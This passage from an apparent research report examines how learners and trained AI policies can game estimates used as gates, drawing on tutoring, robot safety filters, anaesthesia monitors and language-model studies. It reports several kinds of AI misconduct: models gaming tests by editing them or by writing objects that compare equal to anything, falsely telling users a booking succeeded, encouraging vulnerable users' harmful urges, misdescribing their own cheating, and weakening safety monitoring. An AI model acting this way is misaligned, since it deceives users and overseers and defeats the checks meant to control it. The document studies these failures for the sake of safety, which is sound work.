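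Both tactics produce right answers that the estimator can't distinguish from those of a student who knows the concept. Kupei is therefore much more direct evidence that students exploit a mastery gate than the classroom studies of hints and guessing are. But Li and colleagues did not test the students outside the platform, so nobody knows how many of them passed a concept they had not learned.

The designers then limited how many practice sets a student could do on a concept before a 36-hour pause, warned students when they were on their last chance of the day, and made some of them review a video or notes. Over the next 15 days, quitting to look up answers fell by 64% in mathematics and 42% in English. Working through the sets until questions repeated fell by about 20% in both subjects, but these drops were not statistically significant. Li and colleagues suggest adding enough exercises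 to make repetition impractical.

The share of right answers also rose, from 60% to 66% in the first practice set in mathematics. This is weak evidence of learning, because successful gaming also produces right answers. There was no comparison group during the same weeks, so some of the changes may have had other causes.

Li and colleagues had considered deleting the record of past answers, but expected students to switch to the other tactic or write the answers down. That expectation was reasonable, since students had found another way to game an earlier tutor when it delayed its hints to discourage gaming.

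### Delaying hints and feedback

Another approach is to withhold help until students have finished a whole set of exercises. A randomised trial tested this with seventh-grade students in the south-eastern United States, over nine half-hour sessions of algebra. One group of 402 students could ask for hints at any time, received feedback after every answer, and could keep trying until they were right. A second group of 385 worked on the same problems but could submit only one answer to each, and got hints and feedback at the end of the set. (Two further groups used algebra games.)

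In the group with immediate help, a detector found gaming in about 5% of the logged time. It found at least one instance for 94% of students, whereas observers in 2004 saw 24% of students gaming. The detector's figure is higher partly because the detector checked everything the students did.

The group with delayed help had little opportunity to game, so the researchers could not observe which students in it would have gamed. They used the first group to work out how gaming related to test scores, mathematics anxiety and other characteristics, then estimated each student's tendency to game from those characteristics.

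For a student with an average tendency to game the system, delaying help lowered the post-test score by about 0.10 standard deviations. The effect became more favourable as that tendency increased, but was positive only for about the top 5% of students. Even their benefit is uncertain, because the analysis gave a 10% probability that the effect instead becomes less favourable as the tendency increases. Delaying help for everyone would therefore probably reduce learning for most students and benefit at most a few.

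The trial measured what students learned and did not use a mastery estimate to decide when they could move on. Delaying help would give an estimator better evidence, because every answer it received would be a first response given without hints, but the trial did not test this. A tutor could get some of this benefit by withholding help only on the exercises that count towards the gate, and still help students on the others.

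### Effects on the accuracy of the model

Gaming can also affect students who never do it, because developers fit knowledge-tracing models to everyone's answers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling* by adding simulated gaming to two real data sets. One had 942,752 records from 1,709 American middle-school students using ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform. The other had 240,237 actions by 59 high-school students using an algebra tutor.

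They tested three models: Bayesian knowledge tracing, the Additive Factors Model (a regression that accounts for how often a student has practised a skill), and Deep Knowledge Tracing (a neural network). They trained each model on 80% of the data, with simulated gaming at rates of 5%, 25% or 50%, and tested it on the unaltered remainder. Accuracy was the chance that a model ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

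| Simulated behaviour | What Liu and colleagues changed | Average change in accuracy | Largest fall they describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless guessing | Turned right answers into wrong ones | −15.2% | −28.1% |
| Hint abuse (ASSISTments only) | Added 3–5 quick hint requests, often followed by a right answer | −1.8% | −8.6% |
| Trying answers in turn | Added quick wrong answers followed by a right one | About 0% | −5.2% |

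The changes are relative, so a fall of 28.1% would take a model from 0.70 to about 0.50, which is no better than chance. The three largest falls were all for the Additive Factors Model, when the researchers split the data separately for each skill. When they kept all of a student's records together, hint abuse made that model 0.2% to 1.2% more accurate.

The behaviour that reduced predictive accuracy most does not help a student pass a gate, because it produces wrong answers, which lower the estimate. The two behaviours that end in a right answer had little effect on accuracy. Liu and colleagues suggest that Bayesian knowledge tracing can absorb such patterns into its guess and slip parameters, which may make the fitted model degenerate. A developer who monitored only predictive accuracy could therefore miss the kinds of gaming most likely to get a student through a gate.

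However, the experiment does not show that these behaviours got learners through any mastery gates, because Liu and colleagues left mastery estimates to future work. They also do not specify whether the added hint requests counted as wrong answers, which would largely determine whether hint abuse raised or lowered an estimate. The unaltered data came from real students, some of whom were presumably already gaming, so the experiment compares more gaming with less.

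### From students to trained policies

Students have found weaknesses in ordinary mastery gates without any technical knowledge of the estimator. In their study of two groups of students, Baker and colleagues report seeing students teach each other new ways to game the tutor. The researchers warn that if the tutor's response to gaming gives students a reason to fool the gaming detector, the detector will quickly become ineffective.

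A trained tutoring policy would control the exercises and hints, whereas a student controls the answers and can get help from outside the software. Students also care about things other than passing. Most of those in the 2004 classrooms were never seen gaming the tutor, although all of them had the opportunity. A policy trained only on reward would have no other goals to restrain it, and could use a successful tactic on every student it taught. But it would first have to discover the tactic during training, while a student can hear about it from a friend.

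Learners and tutoring policies can both exploit some of the weaknesses. The redesign of Kupei did little to fix the problem of repeated exercises, and a tutoring policy could easily exploit it if it could choose exercises freely. In the worked example, the tutor could set three exercises that the student gets wrong, show the answers, and set the same three again. If the student remembered the answers, the estimate would reach 0.95 after six exercises, even with first-response scoring and no credit for hints.

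## What happens when robots and medical devices act on an estimate of safety?

A robot's hidden state is often a physical quantity, such as its distance from a wall, and engineers can sometimes prove a limit on the error in estimating it, which designers of tutors mostly cannot do. With such a limit, a safety filter can guarantee safety under any policy, including one trained to get past the filter.

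### The guarantee for a bounded error

Let m(x) be the safety margin in state x, which is negative when the state is unsafe. For a robot near a wall, the margin could simply be the distance to the wall. Suppose the margin changes by at most L for each unit of change in the state. If x is the true state, x̂ is the estimate, and the two are never more than e apart, then

m(x) ≥ m(x̂) − L‖x − x̂‖ ≥ m(x̂) − Le.

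If the estimated margin is at least Le, the robot is therefore safe. For the wall, L is 1, because moving one centimetre changes the distance by at most one centimetre. If the position error never exceeds 10 cm, a filter that keeps the robot at an estimated distance of at least 10 cm will prevent a collision.

The derivation uses the largest possible error, so its result holds whether the policy meets errors by chance or selects them. A policy could always stay where the estimate is 10 cm too optimistic and still not hit the wall.

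The guarantee no longer holds if the policy can steer the robot into places where the error exceeds e. Suppose the engineers measured e as 10 cm in well-lit rooms, but the error reaches 60 cm in a dark corridor that is also a shortcut. The filter would let the robot drive at an estimated 30 cm from the wall, even though the estimate could be off by twice that. A policy rewarded for arriving quickly would learn to use the corridor.

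One solution is to compute the bound while the system runs. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, in *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems*, combine a filter with an estimator that has a provable error bound. In simplified form, the bound after each step is

e(k+1) = ρe(k) + σ,

where ρ is the share of the old error that can remain after a new measurement and σ is the most that new disturbances can add. If ρ is 0.8 and σ is 2 cm, the bound settles at σ/(1 − ρ) = 10 cm. A second version also uses the latest measurement, and its bound grows when that measurement differs from the prediction. The filter looks several steps ahead and changes the policy's action as little as it can while keeping a margin large enough for the bound.

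Brunke and colleagues prove that this keeps the system within its constraints under any policy, and they demonstrate it on a simulated mass on a spring. The proof assumes that the equations of motion are known and that disturbances never exceed a stated size. If the policy can drive onto ice or into glare, engineers have to account for those conditions when they choose that size.

### Filters built on learned models

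For some hazards, such as a stack of blocks that may topple, nobody can write down the margin as a formula. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, build the filter on a learned world model instead. An encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers z (544 of them in one experiment). A classifier that has learned from labelled failures turns z into a margin m(z), and the world model predicts the next z for any action. From these, another network learns a safety value, which without its discount factor is

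V(z) = min{ m(z), max V(z′) },

where z′ is the predicted next state and the maximum runs over the possible actions. V is the smallest margin the robot will meet if it always takes the safest action. The filter lets an action through if the predicted V afterwards is above a small threshold, and otherwise substitutes the action with the highest V.

Every quantity in this formula is an estimate, and no known bound e covers its error. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) illustrates the problem with a simulated car. The world model's training data never showed the car entering one of two forbidden regions. For a path into that region, the model predicted that the car would jump out of it to a safe place, so the filter would rate the path as safe.

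The maximum in the formula makes such errors more harmful because it picks the action with the best predicted outcome, whether or not the prediction is right. The filter's own backup controller is therefore a learned policy that maximises an estimate. Seo and colleagues found that the ordinary filter overrated unfamiliar actions and so proposed unsafe ones. In this case, the safety mechanism itself selects for errors, before any outside policy exploits them.

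Their remedy is a warning based on uncertainty. Several networks each predict the next state, and the part of their disagreement that random noise does not explain indicates how unfamiliar the transition is. The filter treats a transition as a failure if this number exceeds a threshold. Seo and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 random starting positions:

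| Filter | Failed | Succeeded safely | Ran out of time | How often the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Learned filter, no warnings | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| Warnings about unfamiliar transitions | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |
| Warnings that also react to random noise | 18% | 54% | 28% | 51% |

The warnings cut failures by a third compared with the ordinary filter, but one attempt in five still failed. The cruder warnings in the last row had the lowest failure rate, mainly because the arm often did not finish the task.

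The share of unsafe states that the filter recognises depends on the warning's inputs and threshold. In a test with the simulated car, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states when the warning was based on both the current state and the action. It recognised 56% when the warning was based only on whether the predicted state looked familiar, because a wrong prediction can look like an ordinary safe state. Raising the threshold by 0.3 above its calibrated value reduced the 95% to 43%.

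Seo and colleagues calibrate the threshold on recordings like those in the training data, so that familiar transitions rarely trigger a warning. This limits false alarms but not missed hazards. They also point out that the world model can be wrong about familiar situations, and that the warning comes from separate networks, which may not reflect the model's real uncertainty. A policy could exploit either weakness by finding transitions where the networks agree and are all wrong. The arm's task policy had no opportunity to do this because it learned the task before the researchers added the filter. The 20% is therefore not an estimate of how often a policy trained behind the filter would fail.

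### Hazards that the camera does not show

Uncertainty warnings help little if the sensor carries no information about the hazard. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. It did so in all 20 trials with both a thermal camera and a colour camera, but failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 with the colour camera alone.

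A standard accuracy test could have missed the problem. A simple classifier using the colour images was right 87% of the time about whether the wax was too hot. But its accuracy was only 63% when safe and unsafe images counted equally, where guessing would give 50%. Kim and colleagues estimate that a colour image removes about 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax is too hot, compared with 80% for a thermal image.

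They improved the filter by training the world model to predict thermal images from colour ones. The filter still had no thermal camera in use, but it lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It did not get better at judging the temperature, because its colour images still carried little information about it, and it lifted the pan earlier than necessary. It seems to have learned that lifting the pan reduces the danger.

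In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might be full of rice or empty. The camera could show a spill only after it had happened. The camera-only model had estimated the chance of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, this happened once in 50 trials. Kim and colleagues then recalibrated both filters, which reduced spills to 14% for each. But when the bottle was empty, the camera-only filter allowed 18% of harmless pours, while the filter with touch allowed 60%.

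A policy could exploit an estimate like this one without influencing it. If the policy were rewarded for melting wax quickly, it could leave the pan on the hotplate, because the estimate would hardly respond to the danger. The recalibration might not prevent this, because it assumes that movements in use resemble those in the calibration data, and training against the filter would change the policy's movements.

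### An opponent that learned to confuse the filter

In the experiments so far, nobody was trying to mislead the estimator. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) studies a simulated car that meets a person crossing the road. The person is either a pedestrian, who moves at up to about 2 metres per second, or a Segway rider, who can reach about 8. The car has to infer which it is and where the person is heading, and it updates these estimates as the person moves. The filter prepares for every movement a pedestrian or a rider could make, but ignores either possibility if its estimated probability falls below 0.2.

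Hu used reinforcement learning to train an opponent that controlled the person and tried to cause accidents. The opponent learned to move in ways that kept the car's belief about what kind of person it faced close to uniform, which made it hard for the car to work this out in time. The evidence for this tactic is one representative run, and Hu does not report how often the opponent used it.

Under a uniform belief, with a probability of 0.5 for each possibility, the filter accounts for both, and the car only loses some freedom to manoeuvre. The belief becomes dangerous when it has ruled out a rider and the person then moves as only a rider can. Hu's guarantee requires that the person's actual movement always lie within the set the filter accounts for. If this holds and the safety value is exact, the car stays safe whatever the opponent does to the belief.

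In practice the condition sometimes failed, and this led to most of the accidents. In 20,000 simulated encounters, the inference was wrong in 475, and 338 of those (71%) ended unsafely. When the inference was right, only 100 of 19,525 (0.5%) did. From these results, Hu certified the filter as at least 97.34% safe. Hu then trained a classifier to predict from the starting situation whether the inference would hold, and let the filter operate only where the classifier predicted that it would. This excluded about 5% of situations and raised the certified figure to 99.21%. In 101 of the 107 remaining failures, the inference was wrong and the classifier had not predicted it.

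In a separate test of 1,000 encounters with a trained opponent, the belief-based filter kept the car safe in 94.3%, compared with 77.7% for a filter that considered only physical positions. However, the certificates hold only for the one opponent Hu tested, and only if the filter's actions do not change the distribution of encounters. An opponent trained to exploit the new classifier could succeed more often.

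The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can find ways to move an estimate that a safety filter depends on, though the opponent moved it, not the policy under constraint. The opponent kept the belief vague. The car's own policy would instead gain from a belief that rules out the fast rider too early, because the filter would then permit more. Hu did not test whether the car's policy could learn to produce such a belief.

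*Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) defines the safety constraint in terms of the robot's belief. In the paper, a robot arm inserts an object into a partly filled slot whose position it knows only roughly. With the strictest setting, the average safety margin over the worst 5% of outcomes must not be negative, which implies at least a 95% chance of safety. In simulation, the arm succeeded 82% of the time with no contact violations, compared with 55% for a version that largely ignored rare bad outcomes and 50% for a more conventional method. The 95% is calculated from the robot's belief, so the proof does not guarantee that level of safety if the belief is wrong.

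### Gating on predicted hazard

A controller can also skip the hidden state and estimate the danger of each action directly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, train a network to predict the risk r(o, a) that action a will soon lead to a safety violation, given a summary o of recent observations and actions. The controller may choose only actions with

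r(o, a) ≤ 0.25,

and takes the one it values most highly. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk.

They tested this on simulated diabetes patients, with a controller that chose insulin doses every three minutes. Adult patients spent 82.0% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 77.3% under an ordinary reinforcement-learning controller. But they spent 4.2% of the time with dangerously low glucose, compared with 2.2%. Low glucose is the most immediate danger of too much insulin, and the gate did not reduce it for adults. Adolescents did better on both measures. In a navigation task, gating cut the safety cost by about two-thirds and the reward by about half.

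Liu and colleagues report that the predicted and actual risks were on the same side of the threshold 98% of the time. But they calculated the "actual" risk with the controller's own risk formula, replacing only the predicted glucose response with the real one. The test shows that the network predicted glucose well, but they acknowledge that it did not compare the risk with an independent clinical measure. If the formula underestimates some danger, both risk values will be equally too low.

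The gate can also bias the controller toward actions that are riskier than the network predicts. The controller picks the most valuable action that passes the gate, which favours valuable actions whose risk the network underestimates, and its reward includes a penalty for predicted risk. Liu and colleagues did not examine whether this selection had an effect.

### Awake patients with an anaesthetised reading

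A medical monitor's reading can change while the condition it is meant to measure stays the same. One example is the bispectral index, a number from 0 to 100 that a monitor calculates from electrical signals on the forehead to indicate how deeply a patient is anaesthetised. Anaesthetists usually aim for 40 to 60 during surgery.

In an experiment published in 2015, Peter Schuller's group gave ten fully awake volunteers drugs that relax the muscles but do not affect consciousness. The volunteers could communicate with one forearm, which the researchers had kept free of the drugs. The index first dropped to about 80, then fell sharply several minutes later, reaching lows of 44 and 47 on the two versions of the monitor. In some volunteers it stayed below 60 for several minutes. It did not return to its earlier level until the volunteers could move again.

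The monitor had apparently been using muscle activity as a sign of wakefulness. Other monitors have the same weakness. *Response of the GE Entropy™ monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers* (Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery, 2023) reports that a competing device, when the recordings were replayed to it, gave readings below 60 in 17 of 19 trials. *Response of the Conox quantitative electroencephalographic monitor to neuromuscular block* (Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery, 2025) reports that a third device did so in 15 of 19. These results show that the fault is common among monitors, but all three come from the same ten people, so we can't tell from them how common it is among patients.

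One of the same drugs can also raise the index. In *Suxamethonium induces a prompt increase in the bispectral index*, Choi, Na and colleagues (2017) observed a rise at the start of anaesthesia and suggested that the muscle twitching the drug causes was responsible.

Suppose a learned controller earned reward for keeping the index near 50 and could give both an anaesthetic and a muscle relaxant. It could learn to lower the index with the relaxant, especially if its reward also penalised using anaesthetic. It would then earn full reward for a patient who was awake during surgery but could not move or speak. A rule that allowed surgery to begin once the index was below 60 would not protect this patient.

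Published learned controllers do not seem to have this option. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) describes one that can only choose doses of propofol, an anaesthetic, and whose reward is the error in the index. Its developers tested it on 15 volunteers. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* reviews six studies of learned propofol dosing that used the index. *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning* reports that some newer controllers also give remifentanil, a painkiller. The controller in *Towards Real-World Applications of Personalized Anesthesia Using Policy Constraint Q Learning* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives only propofol, but is rewarded for keeping blood pressure near a target.

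Many of these controllers could not have learned to lower the index except by giving more anaesthetic. Cai and colleagues explain that researchers usually train them in simulators that calculate the index from the concentration of the anaesthetic in the body. A controller trained on records of real operations, with relaxants among its actions, could learn to lower the index with relaxants instead.

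At least one automated system does give muscle relaxants. McSleepy, described in *Robotic Anesthesia* (Hemmerling, Taddei and colleagues, 2011), controls unconsciousness, pain relief and muscle relaxation together. Its designers added safety locks, such as a button that blocks the relaxant if the patient is hard to ventilate. The paper also describes measuring muscle relaxation by how a muscle twitches when stimulated, which gives a controller a separate reading of the relaxant's effect.

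An anaesthetist may still give a relaxant by hand, so restricting which drugs the controller can give does not make the index reliable. The system tested in *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS* averages the index over three minutes and adjusts the propofol target to bring the index to between 45 and 55. If a relaxant pushed the average below that range, the system could give less propofol to a patient who was already too lightly anaesthetised.

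## Do trained AI systems change measurements instead of what is measured?

The clearest evidence that trained AI systems change measurements instead of what is measured comes from language models. Developers train these models on people's approval, users' ratings and automatic tests, and researchers have repeatedly found models that raise such measurements without doing the work they are meant to track. In most of these studies, however, the measurement was the model's reward or stated goal, and no safety constraint depended on it.

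### Changing the rule or changing its inputs

An agent can collect unearned reward by changing the rule that computes the reward or the information that the rule receives. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) treats the second method, input tampering, as a separate problem. In one of its invented examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving. In another, an agent earns reward for each diamond it appears to have brought to a goal area. It can add fake diamonds to its own view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens, and earns the most by filling the view with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

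In symbols, the observation at time t is

O(t) = O(S(t); Θ(t)),

where S(t) is the state and Θ(t) describes how the observation depends on the features that matter for the task. Input tampering means pushing Θ(t) outside the range that the designer intended. An agent that turns its head also changes Θ(t), but designers expect that. For a tutor, Θ(t) would include the guess rate of the exercises. Exercises naturally differ in difficulty, so the designer has to decide how much variation is acceptable, but a rise from 0.2 to 0.8 would surely be too much.

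Everitt and colleagues apply the causal test from the first section using diagrams in which an arrow means that one variable may influence another. Here a path of arrows runs from the agent's action to Θ, then to the observation and the reward. Because the arrows show only possible influence, the diagrams can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists.

One of their criteria could mislead a designer who applied it to a gate. Under this criterion, if every path from a variable to the reward passes through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative. A gate's estimate doesn't meet this condition, because the executed action depends on the estimate as well as on the agent's choice. The estimate can therefore affect the reward through the executed action without passing through a decision. A diagram that showed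 the estimate only as information for the agent would omit this path and make the design look safe.

Everitt and colleagues also point out that an agent has some incentive to keep its observations accurate if it needs them to act well. That incentive disappears when the agent and the reward rule use different observations. For example, a tutor built on a language model could use a student's written working while the estimator used only whether each answer was right or wrong. The tutor could then distort the estimator's evidence without losing its own evidence of what the student understood.

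### When evaluators see only part of the result

Developers often train language models on human feedback. People compare or rate the model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and training adjusts the language model to score well under the reward model. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses which behaviour this training favours when the evaluators see only part of what happened.

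With unlimited feedback, training selects the policy with the highest apparent return, meaning the return that evaluators would expect given what they saw. Lang and colleagues prove that if this policy has a higher apparent return than the best policy but a lower true return, then it makes evaluators overestimate the results more than the best policy does, gives up true return so that they underestimate the results less, or does both. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation.

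In their main example, an assistant installs a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and may then try to install a second program, worth 10 points if it succeeds and −5 if it fails. The assistant can run the second installation normally, so that the log shows either result, or suppress error messages, so that the log shows only a success. The evaluator sees only the log, and values a hidden failure at −6. Suppose that half of all attempts succeed. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure or never tried.

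| Result of the second installation | True total | Total as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 11 | 11 |
| Failure, shown in the log | −4 | −4 |
| Failure, hidden | −5 | ½ × (−5) + ½ × 1 = −2 |

An assistant that shows its failures earns 3.5 on average, and appears to. One that hides them earns 3.0 but appears to earn 4.5, so training favours hiding. The evaluator could make training favour the honest assistant by assigning a probability above 5/6 to a hidden failure whenever the log is silent.

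An evaluator that is too suspicious causes the other fault. Suppose only one attempt in ten succeeds and the evaluator assigns a probability of 0.9 to silence meaning a hidden failure. The assistant should then stop after installing the driver, which earns 1 point, but the evaluator values stopping at −4.4. Training instead favours an open attempt at the second installation, worth −2.5 on average, because the evaluator can then see that the assistant has hidden nothing.

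Lang and colleagues show that apparent return equals true return if the evaluator knows the policy and reasons perfectly. An evaluator who knew that the assistant always tries and always hides failures would interpret silence as failure and correctly value the policy at 3.0. The perfect estimator in the corridor example did not need to know the policy, because its records included every action. The evaluator here sees only the log, so whenever training changes the policy, it also changes what the same log means.

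If a gate relied on this log and opened unless it found an error message, it would let the assistant through after a hidden failure. A gate that required a success message would stay shut, because hiding a failure does not make it look like a success.

### Experiments before 2025

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four data sets for studying cases in which several measurements can be wrong together. In one, short programs act on a vault that starts with a diamond inside, and three measurements then check the shine, the hardness and the printed list of the contents. A program can remove the diamond and still produce three positive results, for example by leaving a hard rock and altering the code behind the other two checks.

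In the harder part of the training data, 40% of the examples were real positives and 10% were fakes that passed all three measurements. If a gate had opened whenever all three passed, one in five of its openings would have been false. The researchers wrote the fakes and chose the proportions, so this figure does not measure how often a trained model would tamper.

The aim was to detect fakes without being told which examples were fake. One method learned from examples in which the measurements disagreed, since disagreement suggests that something interfered with them. It beat simple baselines on three of the four data sets. On the fourth, where the task was to tell whether a program that passed its tests was correct, no method improved much on the baselines. This task was the most realistic of the four, but it was so hard that even a detector trained on the true answers did poorly.

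In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models by ordinary methods and then measured how well people could judge their work. One model answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choices. Another wrote programs. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

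For the questions, the researchers compared two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and one on people's general preferences between chatbot responses. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests of each problem. This imitated human reviewers, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average.

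| | Questions, specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed. With the specific reward, evaluators choosing between two answers did worse than chance. The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the reviewers' own tests despite being partly wrong.

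The people who judged the final outputs took no part in the training. The models had learned to satisfy an automatic stand-in for human judges, and the same tactics worked on people. A policy trained against one estimator might therefore also get past another with similar weaknesses, even one it had never encountered.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed with an error they could not see. Users gave bad ratings when the model admitted the problem, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the user might not want the trip after all. Falsely reporting success changes the user's estimate of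 whether a booking exists without creating one.

In another setting, users described harmful urges, and some rewarded the model for encouraging those urges. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their urges, while still advising the other users properly. The trained model scored no differently from the original on public tests for flattery and toxic language.

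Language models played all the users, and the researchers told them what kinds of response to reward. The experiment therefore shows how training responds to a small group of vulnerable users, not how common such users are. The 2% result is still a warning for anyone who checks a gate by its average error, because a policy that forced the gate open for 2% of students would raise the overall share of false openings by only about two percentage points.

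### Tests that no correct program can pass

A program that passes its tests may work, or it may merely satisfy the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives coding models tests that contradict the task, so every pass means that a model satisfied the measurement without doing the task. Its "one-off" tasks change one expected result so that a correct program fails, and its "conflicting" tasks add a test that contradicts an existing one. The models were told to follow the task description, to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to edit the tests.

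They altered 103 self-contained programming problems from a benchmark named LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software projects from another, SWE-bench. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off repairs but only 2.9% of the one-off problems. On the conflicting repairs, the rate depended heavily on what else the models could do:

| Conflicting repairs | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
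| Strict instructions | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| Looser instructions | 66% | not given | 55% |
| Strict instructions and a way to flag the task and stop | 9% | 12% | a much smaller fall |

Instructions mattered even more on the self-contained problems. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting ones under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest. Under the strictest instructions, o3 still cheated on 33%.

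The models used both routes that Everitt and colleagues describe. Claude models mostly edited the tests, which changes the rule. GPT-5 and o3 often left the tests alone and changed what the tests received, such as by writing objects that compared equal to anything or functions that returned a different answer on the second call. SWE-bench runs its tests on the files the agent leaves behind, and *Truthgate* (2026) notes that a cheating agent controls those files.

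Making the tests read-only worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which relied on editing them, but could not stop the other tactics. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, though the models also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Letting models resubmit after a failure raised the average success rate on ordinary repairs from 80% to 83%, but also raised the cheating rate on conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

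Other language models read the full record of each attempt and caught 86–89% of the cheating on self-contained problems, but only 42–65% on repairs. In some of the missed cases, the cheating model had justified its change as "backward compatibility", meaning support for older versions of the software.

The exact rates on repairs are less certain than they look. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reused the benchmark, excluded 54 of 348 one-off repairs and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the altered test files were broken, and some would not compile. It is unclear whether including these tasks raised or lowered the original rates. But the broken files cannot explain the cheating on self-contained problems, where the same check excluded only one task of each kind.

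### Models from 2026

More capable models generally cheated more in ImpossibleBench, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. The newest models in the study date from 2025. Later models were given different tests, so their rates are not directly comparable with those above.

The summary *Reward Hacking* reports how often Anthropic's models cheated on the company's own impossible coding problems. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% of them, or 37.5% when instructed not to. The later Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5%, or 20.0% with the instruction. On impossible tasks that require operating a computer through its screen, the instruction reduced Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rate was higher with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

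OpenAI tests whether a model goes beyond its assigned scope when a task is difficult or impossible. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48.2% of the time without its production safeguards, and that the later GPT-6 Astra never did on this test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. It also advises reading such results alongside evidence that the model can recognise an evaluation.

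Cheating can also make a measurement of ability almost meaningless. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same setup. METR estimated the model's time horizon, the length of the software tasks it can complete, measured in hours of skilled human work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating. METR considered none of these estimates reliable.

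Models' own accounts of their behavior are not dependable. When AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, questioned models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not consistently admit to the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood the rules. In earlier experiments by Williams and colleagues, the models usually argued in their written reasoning that harmful advice was good for the user.

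The Decoder reports that every frontier model AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat. AISI found that this behaviour depended substantially on how developers had trained a model, not just on its ability. *CheatBench* (2026) extends the evidence beyond software to ten categories of task, including mathematical research and office work, and finds that current models still cheat often.

Models can also interfere with the measurements people use to supervise them. Models trained against a monitor can learn to satisfy it while keeping the behaviour it is meant to catch. In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's disclosure that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

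### From rewards to gates

None of these studies trained a policy whose permitted actions depended on a learned estimate. In the experiments of Wen and Williams, a higher measurement directly increased the reward. In ImpossibleBench, passing the tests was part of the assignment, but it did not allow the model to do anything it could not do before.

A model that has learned to change a measurement used to rate it should also be able to change that measurement when it is used as a safety constraint, because the same actions change it in both cases. For example, a model that has learned to falsely report a successful booking to get a good rating could make the same report to a gate that requires a booking before it releases a payment. Whether it would do so depends on whether it gains from the payment.

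ImpossibleBench also weakens the case for adding the gate only after training as a defence. Zhong and colleagues did no training. The models already had habits acquired elsewhere, read about the tests in their instructions or files, and found ways to pass them. A tutor built on such a model might do the same with a gate it had not been trained with.

Training pushes a policy differently when a measurement opens a gate than when it is rewarded directly. For example, the tutor's gate opens after three right answers, and a student who knows no algebra gets 20% of ordinary exercises and 80% of easy ones right. If the tutor raises its share of easy exercises from 10% to 20%, the student's chance of a right answer rises from 26% to 32%. With a reward of 1 for each right answer, the tutor's expected reward over three exercises rises by 0.18. The chance of three right answers rises only from 1.8%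 to 3.3%, so the gate gives a weaker push than the reward unless opening it is worth at least 12 times as much as a right answer.

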